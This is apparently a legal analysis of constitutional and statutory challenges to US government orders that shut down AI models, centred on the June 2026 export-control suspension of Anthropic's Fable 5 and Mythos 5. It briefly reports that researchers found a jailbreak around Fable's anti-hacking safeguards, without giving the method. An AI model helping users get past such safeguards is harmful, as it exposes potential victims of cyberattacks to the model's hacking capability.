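# Takings, due process and compensation claims against government orders to shut down AI systems

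## What shutdown orders do and which legal claims they can trigger

A shutdown order is a binding government instruction to suspend, withhold, hand over or destroy an artificial intelligence (AI) model. In the United States, a company that receives one can object on four grounds: the official had no legal power to issue it, the government did not give the company a fair hearing, the order restrains speech, or the order takes private property without payment. The first three objections challenge the order itself, while the fourth seeks only payment and leaves the order in force.

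American courts had no such order to consider before 12 June 2026. That day, Anthropic switched off two of its Claude models for all customers after a letter from the Commerce Department, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Members of Congress have since proposed standing powers of this kind. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a model shut down after certain incidents, such as an unintended action that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a broader proposal from September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

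### Weights, hosted models and downloadable copies

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, lists seven levels of access that developers give to their models, from models that no outsider can use to models that anyone can download along with their code and training data. The important distinction for a shutdown order is between hosted and downloadable models.

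Users reach a hosted model through an app or a programming interface (API), while its weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Whoever controls those computers can end everyone's access at once. A downloadable or "open-weight" model sits on machines all over the world. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove their copies, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no way to recall the copies that people have already made. An order addressed only to the developer therefore does little against a downloadable model. To go further, the government would have to address the people who hold copies, and each of them could raise their own objections.

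The same report puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, points out that the resulting weights come from a mathematical process and so lack the human author that copyright requires, and that patents are a poor fit for most AI advances. That leaves trade secret law, which protects valuable information only while its owner keeps it secret. Publishing the weights gives up that secret, so only a developer that has kept them private, as with a hosted model, still has one to lose.

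### Five kinds of order

**Suspend access.** The weights stay where they are, and the developer stops running the model for some or all users. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lists several such actions: stopping inference (running a trained model to produce answers), ending user access, cutting off particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the system down. The bill would also require the developer to preserve the weights and tell users how the order affects them. The developer loses revenue during the suspension and may lose some customers permanently. Customers lose a service they may have built their own products on, and cloud hosts lose computing fees. People with downloaded copies lose nothing unless the order names them.

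The bill's initial definitions cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power, though the Secretary could revise these definitions. A company that offers someone else's model as a hosted service could also qualify, so a cloud host might receive an order in its own name.

**An order forbidding release** applies before the public has the model. The developer has paid to train the model but cannot sell it, though the order's wording may still allow in-house use. Customers and cloud hosts lose only business they had hoped for, and there are no outside copies for the order to reach. The proposed superintelligence ban would apply even earlier, by forbidding a kind of system altogether.

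A **licensing rule** permits the activity only after an agency has approved it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers a scheme with three possible approval points: before training, before publication of the weights, and before access through an API. It draws on the regulation of aviation, medicines and nuclear reactors, where a company must demonstrate safety before it may operate or sell. The burden on the developer depends heavily on the agency. A quick approval requires some testing and paperwork, whereas a refusal causes as much loss as a ban. Customers and hosts must wait for the decision, and anyone who already holds a copy may need permission to keep using it.

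Licensing and suspension can also overlap. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, the June 2026 letter required Anthropic to get a Commerce Department licence before giving foreign nationals access. If foreign nationals already use a product, such a requirement in effect suspends their access until the department grants the licence.

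The government might order a developer to **hand over a model's weights** so that it can inspect the model, run it, or keep it out of someone else's hands. If the developer may keep a copy, it loses exclusive control of the weights, but its customers may notice no change. The seriousness of that loss depends on what the recipient does with the weights. Publishing them would end the trade secret, as Musser explains, while keeping them secure would preserve much of their commercial value. Weights are often stored on a cloud company's servers, so officials could send the order to that company, which would then have to weigh it against its contract with the developer. If a model has already been published, people who hold copies have no trade secret to lose.

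**Destroy weights.** This is the only one of the five orders that officials cannot later reverse. A developer that still has its code and data could train the model again, but at great expense and without getting exactly the same model back. Customers who have fine-tuned the model (trained it further on their own examples) also lose that work if it depends on the deleted weights. Cloud hosts must find and erase every copy, including backups. A developer loses the most when it holds the only copies. If the model was ever downloadable, some copies will almost certainly survive, and the order will achieve the least when the public already has them.

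### The constitutional protections

Two of the protections are in the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. The Due Process Clause forbids the federal government to deprive any person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and companies count as persons for this purpose. Procedural due process, the form that matters most here, requires the government to give notice and a fair chance to respond. Sometimes a hearing after the order has taken effect, called a post-deprivation hearing, is enough. The Fourteenth Amendment places the same duty on the states.

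The Takings Clause reads, "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". Seizure is the clearest example of a taking. A rule that lets owners keep their property but burdens its use too heavily can also be a taking, known as a regulatory taking. Just compensation normally means the market value of what the owner lost, which may differ greatly from what the owner spent.

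The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are official bans on expression before it takes place. Its relevance to a shutdown order depends on whether a model's weights, the code around them or the text it produces count as expression and, if so, whose.

Without invoking a constitutional right, a company can bring an ultra vires claim, a claim that an official acted outside the powers the law gives them. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies must act, also allows courts to set aside arbitrary agency action.

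### Attacking an order and asking to be paid for it

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a security risk and excluded it from defence supply chains. The designation left the company's models running, but the claims Anthropic brought against it would apply equally well to a shutdown order. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists five claims in the complaint: that the government gave no reasoned explanation, that it retaliated against protected speech, that it punished the company for lobbying, that it offered no notice or hearing before agencies began cancelling contracts, and that what those agencies then did was also unlawful. All five seek to undo the government's decision rather than recover the value of lost property.

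Meltz (2011), in *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*, distinguishes two kinds of suit. In a condemnation, the government goes to court to acquire a particular property and pays for it. In an inverse condemnation, the owner sues because the government has taken the property without going through that process. A developer seeking payment for a shutdown would nearly always have to bring the second kind of suit, arguing that the order amounted to a taking even though it did not mention a purchase.

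A takings suit ordinarily cannot stop a shutdown order. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court said the Takings Clause guarantees compensation for "otherwise proper interference" with property rather than limiting interference as such. After a flood destroyed a church's campground, the county banned building in the flood zone. The Court assumed that the ban had taken all use of the land and decided only the remedy. The county could amend or withdraw the ban, but it would still owe compensation for the time the taking had lasted. The Court left open whether the ban was a taking or whether the county's safety reasons excused it.

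In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a landowner to bring her takings claim straight to federal court. Rose Mary Knick owned farmland with a small graveyard, and her township required all cemeteries to open to the public during daylight hours. The Court added that as long as an owner has some way to obtain payment afterwards, governments "need not fear that courts will enjoin their activities". SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* traces that assurance to concerns the federal government had raised in the case.

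The U.S. Supreme Court traced the rule's history in *Knick*. In the early republic, owners usually could not sue for compensation for the taking itself. They sued for past damage and asked for an injunction, a court order that would remove the government from their land. In the 1870s, state courts began to award compensation and stopped granting injunctions, because money was now an adequate remedy. Congress allowed similar claims against the federal government in 1887 through the Tucker Act, under which owners now sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

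If there is no route to compensation, a court may still strike the measure down. Musser cites a federal appeals court that invalidated a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas and had no compensation mechanism. The Kill Switch bill has no compensation clause either, so a developer seeking payment would have to rely on the Tucker Act.

Challenges to a federal shutdown order and claims for compensation generally go to different courts because the United States is immune from suit unless it consents, and Congress has consented separately to different kinds of suit. The Administrative Procedure Act lets federal courts review agency decisions but not award damages. A company that proves it had no hearing may get one, or a stay (a temporary suspension of the order), and still recover none of its lost revenue. Such a case normally begins in a district court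 unless a statute names another court. The U.S. House of Representatives bill, for example, would send challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington. The Court of Federal Claims can award money but generally cannot make an agency withdraw its order. When the order comes from a town or county, a federal district court can hear both the challenge and the claim for compensation.

A developer's choice between challenging a shutdown order and seeking compensation also affects people outside the case. A successful challenge restores the model for customers and cloud hosts, whereas compensation goes to whoever owned the property and the service stays off. The two arguments are also hard to combine. A company that has called an order entirely unlawful will later have to accept it as "otherwise proper" to seek payment, and the government will point out the inconsistency.

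The table pairs each order with the claim that fits it most directly. Owners may also bring other claims, including one for compensation after a suspension or ban.

| Order | Loss | Likely claim | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend access | Revenue during the suspension; customers' service | No legal power, or no fair hearing | Stay, then an order setting the suspension aside |
| Forbid release | Expected return on a finished model | No legal power, or prior restraint | Injunction against the ban |
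| Require a licence | Delay and compliance costs; the whole market after a refusal | No legal power, unfair procedure, or prior restraint | Court annuls the rule or sends the refusal back to the agency |
| Hand over weights | Exclusive control of a trade secret | Taking | Just compensation |
| Destroy weights | The model and work that depends on it | No hearing beforehand; taking | Stay before deletion; just compensation after it |

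### The order of the questions

The first question is whether a statute authorises the order. If none does, a court can set the order aside without deciding any constitutional question, so a drafter has little reason to refine the rest before identifying the statute. An official who has the power must still use it fairly, so the second question is how much of a hearing the company must receive before the model is shut down and how much can wait until afterwards. The third question is whether the order violates the First Amendment, since even an authorised order with a careful procedure may forbid protected speech.

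These objections help only if a court will hear them in time. Judges may defer to the government on national security, and a stay is useless if the weights are already gone. The next question is therefore whether a court can review the order, and how quickly. The last is whether the government owes compensation, either for an order that stands or for the period in which a struck-down order was in force. Compensation depends on who owned what, whether the restriction went far enough to count as a taking, and how much the property was worth.

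## Checking that a statute allows the order: the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Federal officials need legal authority to issue an order against a private company, and that authority nearly always comes from an act of Congress. The Commerce Department based its June 2026 order on export-control law, which Congress wrote to regulate what leaves the country. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing, so the legal arguments have come mostly from scholars, law firms and members of Congress, along with a lawsuit by one customer, Legion LegalTech.

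### From launch to restoration

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show advanced models to the government before release. The scheme is voluntary, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

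Amazon researchers soon found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on Thursday 11 June. Accounts differ on how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", said the jailbreak gave users the workings of a cyber weapon, and a White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings. Anthropic later tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

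On the morning of Friday 12 June, senior officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met to discuss the model. Around noon the administration asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company told Cai and Haslett that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. Over three calls, officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, while Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow. According to a source in Nolan's *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to pull it. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and disabled both models worldwide within hours.

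Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He gave no reasons and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. "Foreign person" covers foreign companies and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including any who work at Anthropic.

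The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check nationality. The government could therefore argue that it only required a licence and that the company chose the worldwide shutdown. That defence is weak because the order took effect at once, which left Anthropic no time to build a nationality check.

Bloomberg published the letter containing the order on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Some early accounts said there was no written order, perhaps because Anthropic had complained that it received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported this as a lack of "detailed written support" for the government's position.

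Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also exempted those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not mention Fable 5. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new automated filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* gives the same dates for the start and end of the controls.

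### The "is informed" letter and its two legal bases

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian items that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually changes the regulations by publishing a rule, but it can also tell one company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that certain transactions now need a licence.

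BIS has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often ahead of a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore finds nothing new in the use of such a letter. The breadth of this one was unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world, while the chip letters concerned sales to particular buyers.

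Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)**, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations when there is an unacceptable risk of its diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Act, authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It gives notice to a person that they need a licence as an example of such a control.

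To rely on either provision, the government has to show that export law covers the models and that using them remotely counts as exporting them. It also has to justify applying the licence requirement to all foreign nationals.

### Are the models controlled technology?

Export law covers goods, software and "technology", which the Act defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown objects that Lutnick never identified the other item. Commerce may have regarded Mythos as technology for building hacking tools, for example, but the letter did not specify which tools. The regulations' definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and could hardly have referred to models like Mythos.

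Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights the cleanest fit, because whoever has them has the technology itself. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some model weights on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it since.

A court would probably accept that section 744.22(b) can apply to Anthropic's weights, even though they have no active list entry. The section covers any item subject to the regulations, and most software and technology located in the United States is subject to them whether or not BIS has listed it.

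Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could invoke an exception for widely disseminated software. That argument would be much stronger if the model were open-weight. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, but Anthropic never released its weights.

### Does remote use count as an export?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, text travels to Anthropic's computers and an answer travels back, but the weights do not move. The regulations define an export mainly as sending or taking an item out of the country. If a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, that also counts as an export, known as a deemed export.

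In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting customers abroad use cloud software is not an export, provided they receive no underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

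In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have that power. The government can answer that Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and that one chamber's vote does not change the law.

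The government has a better argument based on distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access looks like a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can, with effort, work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a release.

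Rozenshtein raises another theory, that the controlled technology is the model's output. Working attack code might be information "necessary" for developing or using a cyber weapon, and Anthropic plainly sends the model's answers to its users. This theory avoids the problem of release, but it does not match Lutnick's letter, which restricted the models as a whole, even for harmless uses such as help with a spreadsheet, and named no dangerous category of output.

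A court could reject the order for customers but uphold it for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, because those employees do receive the technology. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### From listed countries to every foreign national

Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence users and uses connected with a defined set of countries. Lutnick relied on it to require a licence for British hospitals and Canadian law firms alike. Harvard Law Review calls the choice odd and notes the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

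The government could reply by pointing to the risk of diversion, in which an item reaches a forbidden user through somebody else. For example, a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Paris under a false name. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a related suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic has said that the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the shutdown.

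Even if those suspicions were right, they would justify restrictions on particular customers, or identity checks for everyone, more easily than a worldwide licence requirement. The regulation refers to "specific" exports. A court might accept a broad order for a few days while Anthropic built a way to screen its users, but the justification would weaken each week the order stayed in force.

Section 4817 does not have the same geographical limit, but it poses a procedural difficulty because it authorises controls on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. On 18 June four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed that process (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

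In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He said that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. That may well be true, but the House members had asked about an earlier step, identifying the technology. If nobody had identified Anthropic's models under section 4817, the section offers little support for the letter.

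### How strong is the government's case?

The government's best argument starts with Anthropic's own statement that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Officials believed that the public could now use that ability through Fable, which Anthropic had declined to withdraw. Congress had provided for immediate notices to individual companies because publishing a rule takes months. Anthropic could not tell a foreign agent from any other user, so a narrower order might have achieved nothing. Waiting also risked harm that the government could not undo. As Hoefer (2026) puts it in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, you can't "un-export" a capability once it has spread.

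Most of this explains why the government wanted to act quickly. Much less of it shows that Congress had given BIS control over remote access, which is the weakest part of the legal argument.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard Law Review essay called it "novel and uncertain", but their views are closer than those phrases suggest. Rozenshtein also thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export, and under both analyses the government could restrict access to the weights. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. By the time of the essay, it was known which regulation Lutnick had cited, and one of the essay's main objections is the order's mismatch with § 744.22.

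A court may not uphold an order just because it rests on a plausible reading of a statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable one. Under that standard, the order looks vulnerable as applied to ordinary customers, but getting a ruling may be hard because a statute bars ordinary judicial review of export-control decisions.

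A drafter could avoid some of these problems. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could define the worrying technical features and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the main list. Developers would then know what the government is controlling. New legislation would make control over remote use much safer legally.

### Youngstown and the need for a statute

If Congress had instead passed a much broader law allowing the Commerce Secretary to take "any measures necessary" against national security threats from emerging technology, its wording would easily cover a halt order. The order would still face limits that the Supreme Court has developed for officials who claim large powers.

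The starting point is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3 less than two months after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black found no statute that authorised the seizure and rejected the argument that the President could order it as commander in chief. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes.

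Courts often follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the President acts against Congress's expressed or implied will.

Under the imagined statute, the government would claim to have Congress's permission, which would put it in its strongest position. A developer would have to show that the permission did not cover halting models. Pending bills would help the developer little, because Congress has not rejected the Remote Access Security Act or the AI Kill Switch Act the way it rejected plant seizures in 1947. *Youngstown* would help far more if Congress passed a detailed shutdown law and officials ignored its conditions. For example, the Kill Switch bill would require developers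 to preserve a model's weights, so if it became law, an order to destroy them during a shutdown would contradict it.

### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, a rule for interpreting statutes, courts look for clear authorisation from Congress before accepting that an agency has a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected the EPA's reliance on a seldom-used part of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal.

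An earlier case, *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), is closer to the imagined statute. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted evictions across most of the country. It relied on a 1944 law that allowed fumigation, disinfection, pest extermination and "other measures" that officials judged necessary to stop disease from spreading. The Court thought the listed examples showed what kind of measure Congress meant. It thought stopping evictions was too different from them, and too large a step for such general words to authorize.

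A developer would make the same argument about "any measures necessary". If the statute's examples were inspections, security standards and incident reports, a court might doubt that the general words allowed the government to shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users. The novelty of the claimed power would also weaken the government's case. The Kill Switch bill, by contrast, lists specific shutdown measures, which would largely settle whether the government could order them, at least for systems and incidents that meet the bill's conditions.

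The government could describe an 18-day restriction on one company's models as a minor use of an existing power, but that would be harder to defend if Commerce treated the episode as the start of a general system. S&P Global reported that Kessler told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who bypass the voluntary scheme, and that companies now know this. According to Nolan, an administration official also said that future models above Mythos's capability level would have to go through the government before release. A court could reasonably see such a system as mandatory licensing for the most advanced AI, which the executive order had disclaimed ten days before Lutnick's first letter.

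The government's best argument against applying the doctrine is national security. Some justices think that Congress expects to give presidents wide discretion in foreign affairs and that judges should not demand unusually clear wording in that area.

### The 2026 tariff ruling

The justices divided over that point in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed worldwide tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" imports and other foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Tariffs are taxes. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and Congress normally mentions taxes or duties when it delegates that power.

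Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. The decision therefore does not settle whether a developer could use the doctrine against a national security order.

IEEPA is the obvious alternative to export-control law. The tariff ruling would weaken a halt order under IEEPA less than one might expect. The Act does not mention tariffs, but it lets the President "prevent or prohibit" transactions involving property in which foreigners have an interest. Cutting off foreign users is much closer to those words than taxing imports is. Switching a model off for Americans would be harder to justify, because the government would need to identify the foreign interest in each transaction.

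IEEPA's Berman Amendment is another obstacle. It forbids presidents to use the Act to restrict "informational materials", and according to the Harvard Law Review, a model and its answers arguably qualify. An existing emergency order on communications technology would give the government little support, since it concerns risks from foreign products coming into the United States.

The tariff ruling is a greater threat to an order when officials rely on a general word in the statute to claim a quite different kind of power. If a statute let officials "regulate" advanced AI, a temporary suspension might pass as a severe form of regulation. An order to hand over the weights would look more like the steel seizure, and Congress usually grants powers to seize or destroy property expressly. Officials who want those powers over AI models should be able to point to words such as "seize" or "destroy"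 in the statute.

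## Notice and a hearing: what must come before the order and what may follow it

Even when a statute plainly allows a shutdown order, officials owe the company procedural due process, normally before they decide.

The duty to give notice and a hearing applies to decisions about particular people or companies. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court required a hearing for landowners whom the city had charged for paving the street beside their land. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it required no hearing for an order that raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. A law banning superintelligence, or a rule that every developer of large models must hold a licence, resembles the Denver-wide valuation. Developers can lobby against it, but they have no constitutional right to individual hearings first. A letter to one company about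 two named models is much closer to the paving charge.

### Property, or reputation plus a legal right

A company has to show that it lost something the Due Process Clause protects. Other law, such as contract or trade secret law, determines what counts as property. An order to hand over or delete secret weights easily meets this test. A suspension is less clear, because the developer keeps its weights. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), the Supreme Court treated the assets of a business, including its goodwill, as property, but not the mere activity of doing business or making a profit. A developer fighting a suspension therefore has a stronger claim if it identifies particular losses, such as customer contracts it can no longer perform or the right to run its own model.

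Export orders raise a further difficulty because the Supreme Court has held since *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about tea imports, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. The government could use that rule against Anthropic's claim to its foreign customers. The rule would not cover the Americans Anthropic also cut off in June 2026, though the government would reply that it never mentioned them in its letter.

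The company can also claim a loss of liberty under the "stigma-plus" test. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, set out the test for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The company must show damage to its reputation plus either the loss of a legal right or a stigma so severe that it broadly shuts the company out of its trade. The legal-right version goes back to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief posted notices in liquor shops forbidding sales to a named woman. The notices shamed her and took away a right that other residents had, so she should have had a hearing.

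A public order that calls a model a danger to national security and forbids its sale would probably meet this test. A confidential letter might not, since courts generally look for an accusation that the government itself made public. Commerce sent its June letter privately and gave no reasons. A developer in that position would do better to rely on a property interest.

Customers have a weaker claim to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's certification, and the residents wanted a hearing because they would have to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one because the decision affected them only indirectly. The same reasoning would apply to a company that built its product on a suspended model. A customer that owned a fine-tuned version could have a stronger claim if the order required someone to delete it.

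### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Once a company has a protected interest, courts decide how much process it should get, and when, with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received federal disability benefits. Officials reviewed a questionnaire and his medical reports, told him that they thought his disability had ended, and invited a written reply. They then stopped the payments, and he could have a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court found this sufficient after weighing three factors:

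1. the private interest that the government's action affects
2. the risk of a mistaken decision under the procedure used, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost and delay of extra safeguards.

Eldridge lost partly because officials can assess medical reports fairly reliably on paper, and partly because he could recover the missed payments if he won later. A developer whose model goes offline usually gets no such back payment.

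A company can have a lot at stake. In the dispute over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, Anthropic estimated that the government's actions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A company has less at stake in a two-day suspension of one model when customers can switch to an older one. Courts also tend to worry less about a company's revenue than about a person's livelihood. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for example, the Supreme Court required a full hearing before officials could stop welfare payments.

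The risk of error depends on what officials have to decide. Some of the likely questions are technical, such as whether a jailbreak works, whether it gives users anything they could not get from a rival's model, and whether the developer can block it. The developer often has the best evidence on these questions and could run some of the tests in hours. A hearing would add less if the decision rested on secret intelligence about a foreign government's plans. Developers also have a motive to play down a danger, so the value of a hearing depends on having someone present who can check their claims.

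The harm that might occur during a delay weighs against holding a hearing first. If anyone with an account can use a model to attack a hospital's computers, even a one-day delay matters. But officials can often take a step short of a full shutdown, such as blocking the suspicious accounts or disabling one capability overnight while the developer prepares its answer. A court would want to know why they had not tried that.

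### When officials may act before hearing the company

The Supreme Court has allowed the government to act before holding a hearing in several cases that somewhat resemble an emergency shutdown. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The storage company argued that it should have a hearing first, especially as the food could stay in cold storage in the meantime. The Court disagreed, doubting that the barrels could be reliably guarded during a hearing that might take a long time. The owner could sue afterwards, and if the poultry turned out to have been good, the officials who destroyed it would be liable.

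*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) went further, because the product was harmless. Federal officials seized shipments of a vitamin supplement called Nutrilite after concluding that its sales booklet was misleading. They decided they had probable cause without first hearing from the company, and they made 11 seizures within a few months. The Court held that when only property is at stake, a hearing at some stage is enough, and the company would get one in the court cases that followed each seizure. It also reasoned that Congress could protect buyers from false cures as well as from dangerous products.

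The federal mining law in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981) is closer still to an AI shutdown power. Inspectors had to stop a mine immediately if it created an imminent danger to the public or was likely to cause serious environmental harm. Mine operators pointed to closures that officials had later overturned. The Court replied that mistakes occur under any system of regulation. Looking at the procedure as a whole, it found that the statute defined the danger in reasonably objective terms and let operators request temporary relief, with a reply due within five days.

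These cases help an official who must halt a model quickly, but they do not justify every shutdown that someone calls urgent. In each case, Congress or the city had authorised summary action against a defined kind of harm, and the owner could get a real hearing afterwards. *Hodel* would give much less support to a statute that let the government suspend models "in the interest of national security" without defining the danger or providing any later procedure.

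Officials may also need to act without notice because a warning could prompt the owner to move the property. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed Puerto Rican officials to seize a yacht without notice, since its owner could have sailed it away. Model weights are far easier to move than a yacht. If officials had evidence that a developer planned to copy its weights to a server abroad, they could probably seize or lock them first. This argument is weak if the developer is an established company with strong reasons to keep its weights secret and officials only want it to stop running a model it hosts.

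### How soon the later hearing must come

In 1976, New York racing authorities suspended the harness-racing trainer John Barchi for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a stimulant following a race. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that they could suspend him before a hearing, because the drug test gave them good grounds. But New York law set no date for the later hearing and gave officials another 30 days to decide after it. The Court found this unconstitutional because Barchi could easily have served the whole suspension before learning whether he deserved it.

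In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court ruled for a banking regulator that had suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The statute entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Court considered how much the delay would hurt him, why the government needed the time, and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. It gave the indictment heavy weight because the grand jury, which was independent of the agency, had already found probable cause.

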